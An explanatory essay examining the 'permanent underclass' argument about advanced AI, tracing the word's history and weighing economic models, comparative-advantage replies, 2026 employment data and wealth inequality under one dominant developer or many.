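# The "permanent underclass" argument about advanced AI, with one dominant developer and with many

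## What "permanent underclass" means and how the argument runs

A permanent underclass is a lasting class of people whose work has little or no market value and who cannot acquire wealth by other means. Since 2025, people in and around the AI industry have used the phrase to forecast that AI will enable machines to do nearly all paid work, that the owners of machines and other capital will grow much richer than everyone else, and that people's economic positions will then stop changing. The journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) describes a belief that people have limited time left to build wealth, after which the rich will put superintelligent machines to work and everyone else will live on "welfare scraps". Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen.

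### Myrdal's word and its later career

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "under-class" into American debate in the early 1960s, most fully in his book *Challenge to Affluence*. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) describes Myrdal's mechanism in *READING*, a newsletter post on the book. Machines on farms and in factories were reducing demand for unskilled labour and many old crafts, while demand for educated workers rose. Large firms increasingly hired by credentials, tests and interviews, which shut out the same people again. The educated could work overtime while others went years without a job. The children of the jobless grew up in slums, went to poor schools and ended up in the same position as their parents.

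In October 1963, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books summed up the outcome by saying that displaced workers would be "not only unemployed but unemployable", but complained that Myrdal asserted this lopsided economy more than he demonstrated it. Myrdal did not think technology alone produced the result. In Sweden, where labour was scarce and the state paid for retraining and relocation, he saw automation raising wages without leaving a pool of excluded workers.

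A year later, a group of American activists and academics went further. *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964) argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, through which an industrial economy had distributed the right to consume. If machines took over production, people without jobs would have to rely on minimal welfare payments, however much the machines could make. The committee thought it could already see "a permanent impoverished and jobless class". It noted that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced, and that private industry had created, by its own efforts, only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962. It called for everyone to have a right to an adequate income.

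Events went against both forecasts almost immediately. DeLong recounts that the decade after Myrdal's book brought some of the strongest growth in modern American history, and unemployment fell sharply. That is a good reason not to infer a permanent underclass from a few years of weak hiring. It is weaker evidence against the AI version, because the machines of the 1960s replaced particular skills and left others for people to move into, while the AI version makes the new claim that none will be left.

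Sun is right that the word originally described factory workers left behind by postwar automation, but it probably gained currency later than the 1960s, the date she gives. Robert Aponte, in *Definitions of the Underclass*, searched the poverty literature of that decade and found very few uses. In one of them, from 1964, Tom Kahn of the League for Industrial Democracy applied the word to the long-term unemployed because their joblessness looked permanent. The word became common only after August 1977, when Time magazine ran a cover story called "The American Underclass" a month after looting and arson in New York. In 1981 a New Yorker series by the journalist Ken Auletta established a different meaning, a group set apart by its members' behavior as well as their poverty.

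The sociologist Loïc Wacquant traces the word through these years in his 2022 book *The Invention of the "Underclass"* and distinguishes three senses. Myrdal used it for a position in the economy, and think tanks used it for a set of antisocial behaviours. The sociologist William Julius Wilson developed a third sense, in which the neighbourhood multiplies disadvantage. Wacquant dates the word's dominance to roughly 1977 to 1997 and judges that it served largely to accuse poor Black city dwellers. The claim that welfare itself creates an underclass belongs to the same period.

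City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* suggests that Silicon Valley probably settled on the same word by coincidence. The engineers' meaning is closer to Myrdal's than to Auletta's, because in their version people lose their place because of machines, regardless of their conduct. Ability sometimes plays a part. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in January 2026 of an underclass of people who are unemployed or on very low wages. He said it would begin with people of "lower intellectual ability" and take in more of the population as AI improved.

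### The San Francisco joke

The current phrase spread as a joke. In the New Yorker in October 2025, Kyle Chayka traced part of its circulation to Jayden Clark, a former musician turned entrepreneur in San Francisco who runs a satirical account on X. One of Clark's posts gave readers "2 years to create a podcast" if they wanted to escape the underclass. Clark told Chayka that the people he was mocking expect a future in which nobody works and anyone who has not already got in has no further chance to move up. Chayka explained that people with capital will buy "compute", the processing power on which AI runs, and use it for work that once required employees, leaving people without capital few alternatives.

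The joke is usually a countdown. The number is however many months or years the speaker believes are left before AI can automate almost all work, according to another article in City Journal. Readers have often credited the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting human-level AI by 2027. The columnist Van Badham did so in *AI might be creating a ‘permanent underclass’*, but *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a post on the marketing firm Pulsar's blog, notes that Aschenbrenner never seems to have used the phrase in public. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, says the idea was inspired by articles by Laine, by Bear, and by Trammell and Patel, who argue about what happens to inequality when capital can replace labour.

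It is hard to say how many people mean it. Sun explains in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026) that she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for her essay. She found her industry sources gloomier in private than on the record. In a later conversation with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, she called the phrase in many ways "a meme and a hyperbole" and doubted that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. She did find a milder view nearly everywhere, that AI will by default raise inequality and make it harder to move up.

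These interviews are good evidence of what the industry thinks but much weaker evidence that it is right. Sun herself cautions that programmers have watched AI transform a field where training data is plentiful, the relevant context is on the computer, and anyone can check whether the code runs, and that most jobs lack those features. Alexander also discounts the mood, noting that poor people are not the ones spreading the meme and that it worries comfortable people who fear being merely well-off when others become oligarchs. He has a point, but people's motives for worrying do not determine whether they are right.

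### Some economic terms

The argument depends on the labour share, which is the part of national income that employers pay as wages, and the capital share, which is the part that goes to the owners of machines, land, buildings and firms. If an economy earns $100 and $60 of that is wages, the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent.

A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. Suppose an economy's income is $100 and workers receive $60 of it. If AI raises that income to $1,000 while the labour share drops to 12 percent, total wages double to $120. The underclass argument requires wages to fall toward nothing for most people, and the labour share alone doesn't show whether they do. Sun reports that most economic research expects mass automation to lower the labour share, but this is a much smaller part of the case for an underclass than people who quote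 it often imply.

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. An owner earns it because the resource is scarce or protected from competition. If a company can run an AI service for $10, including a normal return for its investors, and sells it for $25, the other $15 is rent. The company keeps that $15 only while no rival offers the same service for less.

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world at a given time. Sun counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three leading laboratories.

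### The premises

Sun and Chayka report a mood, and neither sets out a formal argument. Put in order, though, the claims they describe come to this:

1. AI, with robots where the work is physical, does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people.
2. Income then goes to the owners of capital.
3. People without capital can no longer acquire it.
4. Politics does not correct this.
5. (Optional.) One developer gets there first and keeps most of the gains.

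Premises 1 to 4 make up the ownership argument, in which owners of capital in general gain as labour loses value, however many AI developers there are. The monopoly argument adds premise 5.

Wages link premise 1 to premise 2. An employer who can get a job done by machine for $2 an hour will not offer a person much more than $2 an hour for the same job, whatever the person needs to live on. As machines get cheaper, the most an employer will pay a person falls too. The money that used to go to the employee now goes to whoever owns the machine, the chips, the power supply or the land under them, or to customers through lower prices.

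Premise 3 supports the claim that the underclass would be permanent. Most people who own capital they didn't inherit bought it with their wages, so without wages people would lose the usual way of acquiring it. The software writer swyx, in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, accepts that the gaps are real and growing but rejects this premise. He argues that AI makes it easier than ever to learn English, learn to code or start a company, so people with initiative will be able to climb. This is a fair reply to someone who expects AI to do half of all work, but a poor one to someone who accepts premise 1, because learning a trade faster is of little use when nobody pays people to practise it. Although his title is about permanence, he and the pessimists disagree mainly about premise 1.

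Some versions of the argument also claim that the people at the top will stay there. The Chinese business account 格隆 (2026) doubts this in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (roughly, "A terrifying concept is going around Silicon Valley"). It argues that modern elites depend on information that others lack, control of sales channels and the size of their organisations, and that AI undermines all three. One example is Chegg, an American homework-help company that has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. The objection is sensible, but it doesn't change the definition of a permanent underclass, because fortunes could change hands every few years among owners while everyone else remained shut out.

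The argument needs premise 4 because a government could tax the owners and pay everybody else, so someone can accept the first three premises and still think the outcome avoidable. People who expect governments not to do this often point to economic leverage, the bargaining power people have because others need their work, taxes or military service. Amodei has said that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person having this leverage, and that losing it would be frightening. His co-founder Jack Clark told Sun that whether an underclass forms is "basically a societal choice", and Sun herself says much the same.

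Premise 5 comes from the way AI companies talk about their race. If a machine that can replace human workers is inevitable, Sun writes, then every company should try to be the one that builds it and collect a valuation larger than today's economy. But in the San Francisco consensus she describes, wealth and power also go to "the existing owners of capital", which is the ownership argument and doesn't require a single winner. The two arguments differ over who escapes the underclass. A dentist with a broad index fund does well, or at least keeps up, under the ownership argument, but under the monopoly argument is safe only if the fund holds a large enough stake in the winning company. Many landlords and factory owners could also lose income as that company charged them for every task. The monopoly argument is more alarming but easier to refute, because it requires premise 5 in addition to everything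 the ownership argument requires. Showing that several developers will share the lead would refute premise 5 but not the other four.

### What falls under the definition

Temporary unemployment does not create a permanent underclass, even when it is long. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software and retrains as an electrician has suffered a loss, perhaps a severe one, but she had another job to retrain for. This distinction can be little comfort to the people affected. Sun quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's remark that "the short run can be a lifetime", and a worker who loses a job at 55 may never see the recovery. But if that worker's children can find well-paid work, the loss is limited to one generation rather than permanent.

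Belonging to a permanent underclass is also different from being poor. Many poor people today work, and their work has a market price, even if it is low. Members of a permanent underclass might be comfortable, though Sun's phrase "welfare scraps" suggests a harsher life than the definition requires.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari's "useless class", from his book *Homo Deus*, comes closer. Harari meant people with no economic or military use, who might be adequately fed and housed but have nothing to do. Because his definition doesn't consider ownership, an idle heir with a billion dollars in shares could count as useless despite being far from the underclass.

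A jobless person on a generous public income may or may not belong to the underclass. Her work has no market value, so her status depends on whether she can acquire wealth. She is outside the underclass if the payment leaves her enough to save and buy assets that keep pace with everyone else's. If it covers only a pleasant life, she is in the underclass and depends on whoever sets next year's payment. The form of public support therefore matters as well as the amount. The Triple Revolution committee wanted a guaranteed income. One idea in a paper that OpenAI published in April 2026 was a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. A citizen who really owned such a stake would not meet the definition.

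A retired shareholder also sells no labour, but she is plainly outside the underclass because her income comes from capital. The distinction is less clear for people with smaller portfolios. Someone with $5,000 in shares and a state pension is, for practical purposes, in the same position as someone living on a public income.

The joke is about the highly paid engineer who owns no shares. She is far from being in an underclass today, because her work is well paid and she could buy shares next month. If premise 1 came true, she would keep only what she had saved by then, which is why the countdown preoccupies people in her position. An engineer who earned $500,000 a year and spent it all would be more exposed than a plumber who owned two flats. Some people in the industry are also accumulating capital much faster than others. At Meta, swyx writes, some AI researchers earned about $500,000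 a year while others, in the company's new superintelligence group, earned more than $25 million. Sun told the New Yorker, in a remark that Moneywise repeats, that other tech workers "can't find even a normal salary".

The last case is a care worker whose clients insist on a human being. Her work keeps its market value however good the machines become, because a machine cannot supply what the clients are paying for. Clark's hope for the labour market rests on jobs like hers, and he wants society to create many more posts in teaching and nursing and to pay far better for them. She stays outside the underclass as long as her wage leaves her something to save, which care wages today often do not, and her clients have money. If most of them have lost their incomes, her living depends on what the owners of capital choose to spend on human company, or on what a government can tax from those owners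 to pay her.

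## Whether human work would lose its market value

Premise 1 makes one claim about what machines can do and another about price. For office work, the evidence on what machines can do has grown quickly. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of real work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which took people seven hours on average, and graded the answers. On a subset of 220 tasks, judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. Machines are further behind in physical work and in jobs that require a licence or a human presence.

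Even if machines eventually learn every task, people's work might still sell for a good price. Economists who make the same assumption about the technology disagree about whether it would.

### Substitutes, complements and a worked example

Machines complement labour when having more of them makes each worker more valuable, as a van does for a delivery driver. They substitute for labour when a firm can use them in a worker's place. In Tawil's example, four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Most capital does some of both, so economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can switch between machines and workers. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20 percent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 2, but only about 5 percent more when it is 0.5.

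A standard formula for an economy's output is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much production depends on capital. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). In a competitive market, employers pay what one more unit of labour adds to output, which in this formula is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r).

Let a be 1/3 and L be 1, and let capital grow from 1 to 100.

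| Capital | Elasticity | Output | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 2.67 | 83% |
| 100 | infinite | 34 | 0.67 | 98% |

With an elasticity of 2, r is 1/2, so K^r rises from 1 to 10 and output becomes (10/3 + 2/3)^2, or 16. Capital contributes 10/3 of the 4 inside the brackets, so its owners receive 83 percent of income. The workers' share falls from 67 percent to 17 percent, but their wage quadruples. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by only half, because a hundred machines are of little use with so few people to run them. Nearly all the income then goes to workers, but they earn less than they do with an elasticity of 2.

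So a falling labour share does not imply a falling wage, and in this formula extra capital cannot lower the wage. Even when machines and people are perfect substitutes (the last row of the table), the wage stays at 0.67.

For wages to fall, a has to rise. It rises when machines take over tasks that only people could do before, and wages fall if this happens faster than new capital can make up for. With capital held at 100 and the elasticity at 2, raising a first increases the wage, to 2.78 when a is about 0.44, because plentiful capital can now do more kinds of work. The wage then drops, reaching 0.91 when a is 0.9. When a is 0.95, the wage is 0.48, less than workers earned when the economy had a hundredth of the capital.

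Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a general version of this. In a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation lowers the share and raises the wage. They estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries are all above it, and that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates should be treated with caution because the formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in cents rather than dollars would change them. Their exception, which covers the situation the monopoly argument describes, is more important for the underclass argument. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall along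 with the labour share if owners take a larger share through market power or rents, and not because machines have improved.

### Can labour's share fall to almost nothing?

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in an essay that AI will reduce labour's share of income to zero. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share is plausible but a share of 100 percent is not. He thinks that could happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for people, so that nobody had an advantage in anything, or if capital kept growing without limit while the number of workers didn't.

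The second way depends on savers. People put off spending only if they earn a return for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year, and they must also replace capital that wears out. Once the return on new capital falls to the sum of that rate and the depreciation rate, they stop adding capital. Capital's share of income would then level off, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent. Labour's share would vanish only if the return stayed above that sum however much capital already existed.

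How long savers keep adding capital depends on the return they need. In the worked example, if Y is a year's output and K is measured in the same goods, the return on extra capital with an elasticity of 2 is 33 percent when K is 1 and 13 percent when K is 100, and it never falls below 11 percent. Savers who want 3 percent and lose 5 percent to wear need only 8 percent, so they would keep accumulating forever. But Albrecht points out that AI hardware also loses value when better chips come out, and he thinks a total loss of 30 percent a year is plausible. Savers would then need 33 percent, so in the example they would stop about where they started, with K at 1. Fast progress therefore makes machines more expensive to own as well as better at replacing people.

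This is a good argument against assuming that labour's share must vanish, but it leaves out why chips become obsolete. A newer chip does the same work for less money, so each dollar of savings buys more machine work every year. Obsolescence hurts the old chip's owner without helping a worker who competes with the new one. Albrecht also relies on estimates of the elasticity that are mostly below one, such as Autor and Kausik's 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries together. These estimates come from economies in which machines could not yet do most jobs, and Albrecht accepts that AI may make substitution easy.

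His first way needs a correction, because perfect substitution would make labour worthless only if machine work became free. He writes that labour becomes worthless because firms switch entirely to a robot that is 1 percent cheaper, but a worker who accepts 1 percent less gets the job back. In the table's last row, the wage doesn't fall at all.

In the example of his second way, labour's share shrinks toward zero because capital income grows faster than wages. But wages also grow without limit, so the result isn't the kind of underclass premise 1 describes.

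### Models of full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024) model the danger to wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those below a threshold of computing power that keeps rising. The economy needs every task, so spare capacity in one cannot easily make up for a shortage in another.

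At first people work only on tasks that machines cannot do, where people are scarce and earn more than machines. As machines become able to do more tasks, people crowd into the few that remain. Eventually some people have to take work that machines also do, and everyone's wage then drops to what a machine earns for the same work. This drop can be abrupt and can happen before full automation. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent.

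New capital pushes wages back up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it:

- Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain. Output and wages both grow for ever, output at about 2 percent a year.
- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the end, while output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.
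- Machines can do everything after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- A burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

The parameter values in these simulations imply a wage of about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after a collapse, a loss of nearly two-thirds. They also imply that if some tasks always remain for people, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That rate is very fast by any historical standard, so this result is reassuring for anyone who thinks some human tasks will always be left. Korinek and Suh show that if no tasks are left, wages collapse however much people save.

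Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to sustain wages, which eventually drop to the machine's level even when some tasks are never automated. If society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even after machines can do all the work.

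In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do any work, including physical and social work, given a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may not be. In his model, AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside it. Some supplementary work may stay human for good because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

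Once computers can do a person's job, the cost of the computing caps the wage. The cap also applies to supplementary work, since a higher wage would make that work worth automating. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income goes to zero because computing capacity keeps expanding while the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that all computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second, compared with 10^16 to 10^18 for one brain, and might reach 10^54 in the long run.

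Yet he also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages, so competitive employers outside have to pay workers as a group at least that much. Wages in individual trades can still fall. If computing is plentiful and automation has to wait for better algorithms, a trade's wages can drop suddenly when AI can do its last remaining task, whereas they change gradually if computing is scarce.

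The two models, one ending in a collapse and the other in a raise, differ mostly in their starting point. The economy "before AGI" in Restrepo's proof has no computing resources. Korinek and Suh's wage after full automation equals the wage in their model when machines can do nothing. In both cases workers keep at least what they could earn without the machines, which may be far less than they earn today with the help of a large stock of capital. The zone without AI also needs land and energy, and Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if AI firms compete for these. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand their supply. He also notes that wages and land rents together would still rise, though people who own no land might not share in that gain.

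Reaching that end point can take a long time. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on two opposing forces. Fewer tasks need people, but better tools raise what people can produce in the tasks that remain. If the tools improve fast enough, income from work could hold up until very late in the process.

### Comparative advantage

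A common reply to this argument draws on David Ricardo's theory of trade. Even if one country is better than another at producing everything, both gain from trade when each does what it is relatively best at. By the same reasoning, people who are worse than AI at every task could still find work worth doing.

Suppose an hour of computing can write ten reports or teach two lessons, and a person can write one report or teach one lesson in an hour. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. The person should therefore teach. Since the machine needs half an hour to teach a lesson, if computing costs $40 an hour, the person can charge up to $20 for a lesson and earn up to $20 an hour.

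The theory is correct, but it implies only that trade brings some gain. If computing falls to $1 an hour, the teacher earns 50 cents. She can still buy five reports, because their price has fallen too, and she would be no worse off if she bought only things machines make. But she may be unable to afford goods that depend on something scarce. If data centres compete with her for land and electricity, 50 cents may not pay for a room.

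Restrepo adds that specialisation breaks down when the AI "country" is large enough. If machines did only some of the bottleneck tasks and people did the rest, machine output would keep growing while human output stood still, and the economy would run short of what people produce. Machines therefore take on every bottleneck task, and people no longer earn anything extra for their advantage in those tasks.

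Fitting people into automated work may also be expensive. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell argued that a person might slow down or spoil the rest of a process designed around machines. Today a firm may keep a person in a job because AI does nine-tenths of it slightly too badly. Later, a firm might refuse to let a person do the last tenth for the same reason. In that case the teacher's wage could be zero even though computing still costs money. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people can find work for a long time, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

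### Work that people want a person to do

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, defines the relational sector as the part of the economy where "the human aspect is part of the value" of what people buy. It includes dancers, baristas, and the care worker whose clients insist on a human being. If AI did the paperwork and the diagnosis, a doctor's job could belong to it too, because patients would still pay more to have a person explain the result and support them.

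Fortune (2026) recounts Imas's historical case for expecting this sector to grow. Around 1900, some 40 percent of American workers farmed, compared with less than 2 percent today. As food became cheap, people spent the savings on other things, which created jobs for other workers. If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas argues, people may spend the savings on work done by other people.

He has also tested whether buyers value the human part. In an experiment he described to Patel, people bid real money for an art print. Some bidders thought a person had made it and others thought AI had, and the researchers also varied whether there was one copy or 500. When there was one copy, people paid much more if they thought a person had made it. Having 500 copies greatly lowered the price of the print believed to be human-made but made no difference to the price of the one believed to be AI-made. Imas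 concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

That is evidence of a preference, but its implications for employment are mixed. The premium shrank when the artist's work could reach many people, which suggests that the best job prospects are in one-to-one services, such as nursing and tutoring, where each customer takes up someone's time. The evidence is also limited to art, where people already care who made the work. Imas says that nobody has good data on how much more people would pay for a human in most jobs, and he wants economists to collect it.

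Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work would survive a large enough gap in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from far better medical care because it lacked the human touch. This is convincing for medicine but much less so for a wedding band, and a society could have plenty of both kinds of work.

Trammell's objection is more troubling for Imas. He accepts that people value human work but expects new machine-made goods to absorb the spending. A Mongolian centuries ago, trying to predict life after automation, might have reasoned that people can use only so much yogurt and so many horses and tents, so they would eventually spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. If AI keeps inventing goods that people want, relational work could remain pleasant and human but make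 up only a tiny part of the economy.

Imas has suggested looking at what billionaires buy today, but a commenter on Imas's newsletter objected that their purchases can't show how everyone will spend a larger income. An American on $40,000 a year has perhaps 40 times the average income of medieval England, and the habits of a rich medieval household would be a poor guide to how that American spends money. Trammell's view seems more likely over a long period. He admits the opposite could happen, since people might tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can supply new ones. Even if he is right, singers would not necessarily be poor, because a small share of a very large economy could still pay good wages.

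### What employment data showed in 2026

The most detailed study of AI and jobs so far, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses American payroll records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, then compares employment by age.

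They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

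Firms created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help them work. Base pay hardly changed, which matters because the underclass argument is about wages as well as the number of jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Exposed jobs also employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to 9, and they could no longer clearly rule out chance. Education could be a separate cause of the gap, or AI could be hurting employment in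 jobs with more graduates because it is good at what colleges teach. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) about an earlier version of the study, argue that the pattern is not an early sign of displacement by AI. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

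Layoffs that companies blame on AI are harder to interpret. Imas told Patel that some firms may lay people off mainly to look up to date, so counting these layoffs could overstate AI's effect. But the count would also leave out jobs that firms decided not to fill, which are the losses Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

These data are useful for judging whether AI is already hurting particular groups. New graduates have some reason to worry, but the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment is wrong. The data are a poor guide to full automation, however. In Korinek and Suh's illustration with plentiful capital, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks, so the figures would look excellent until shortly before wages collapsed. We would therefore expect good figures today whether or not the economy is heading for such a collapse. The gap among young workers doesn't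 settle the question either, because a technology that replaced only beginners in office jobs could produce it.

Trammell suggests that it would be more telling to measure how much of a product's price goes to labour anywhere in its supply chain, including the labour that made the machines. By that measure, he told Patel, nothing has yet been completely automated. Capital's share has stayed at around 50 percent even for American computers and electronics. If that share approached 100 percent for some ordinary product, economists would have their first case of production without workers and could see what buyers did with the money they saved.

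## Whether inequality between owners and others would become permanent

If production no longer needed workers, people would have to live on what they owned or on what others gave them. Premise 3, that people without capital could no longer acquire it, then depends on whether anything could replace wages.

In the United States, the best-paid people and the biggest owners are increasingly the same people. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026) call being rich in both ways homoploutia. They measure it as the share of people who are in the top tenth on all three of wages, income from capital and total income. That share is about 3 percent in the United States and has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1 percent, because the rich there don't work for a wage, and successful doctors and lawyers don't own enough to rank among the top capitalists.

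The essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts this group's income from capital at $20,548 a person, or more than $80,000 a household. People in the group can rely on their salaries in a bad year for the markets and on their investments if they lose their jobs. Milanović and Gilman expect this arrangement to end. If AI took away the salary, such a household would still have its $80,000, but the 60 percent of American households with negligible income from capital would have no such income to fall back on.

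### When money can buy talent

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argues that people will no longer be able to rise through talent. He begins by observing that money is surprisingly bad at buying results today. It can buy a factory, but the best people are rare, hard to recognise, and often more attached to their work than to their pay. Newcomers with little money can therefore beat rich rivals. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, flew before the well-funded Samuel Langley. Laine's other main example is weaker. He describes SpaceX as poor compared with Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, but a LessWrong commenter replied that SpaceX never had less money.

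AI that could replace labour would remove these obstacles. A company could make as many copies of the best AI researcher as its chips could run, and the copies would work on whatever it assigned them. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of companies run by AI without having to find founders. The rich would no longer need the labour of talented people, who would have nothing else to sell. Laine concludes that anyone with significant capital when this happens will have a permanent advantage. In his best case, the world resembles a much richer Norway, with AI in the place of oil. Everyone lives well, but children's position in society depends on what their parents did before AGI.

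Another commenter objected that big companies with far more money and talent often lose to upstarts today, and saw no reason for this to change. Laine's reason is that upstarts win by having better people, an advantage they would lose if big companies could clone AI researchers. This explanation is incomplete, because large companies also lose by deciding slowly or protecting an old product, and cloned researchers might not fix those problems. But an upstart that ran on AI would need chips and electricity from its first day. Even if new companies kept beating old ones, their founders would need to have capital already or persuade someone else to lend it.

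### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Laine explains why people without capital might stop rising. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and Patel, explains why the gap between those people and the owners might also keep growing. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to increase indefinitely unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

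In the past, the rich lowered their own returns by saving. They bought more machines, but the number of workers didn't grow to match, so each new machine added less than the one before. The return on existing machines fell too, while workers became more productive and earned more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to a few families who control all the oases in a desert. Any family gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls.

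Under the formula in the previous section, a hundredfold increase in capital cuts the owners' total income from 0.33 to less than 0.01 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but raises it to about 13 if the elasticity is 2. Piketty thought that machines had always been good substitutes for workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that suggests they have been poor substitutes, at least in the United States.

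Full automation would end the correction to inequality between owners and workers because robots would not need people to operate them. Adding another robot would barely reduce the return on existing ones, and owners could keep accumulating capital without passing the gains to workers.

Milanović argues instead, in *Veštačka inteligencija i kraj kapitalizma* (2026), that if AI took over the whole economy, the rate of profit would have to tend to zero. He says Marxist and neoclassical economics both lead to this conclusion. The neoclassical version holds only if something the machines need, such as land or energy, eventually becomes scarce as more machines are added. The owners of that scarce resource would then collect much of the income. A household that owned neither machines nor land might gain from lower prices, but it would be just as shut out of ownership.

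### How unequal ownership already is

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a quarter of the population shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.75.

Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, then corrected it after UBS took its report offline.) About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

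Rich and poor people own different kinds of assets, and the differences favour the rich. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home. A cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots, and very rich people will not want to buy it. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, but the wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the bottom half own 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned none.

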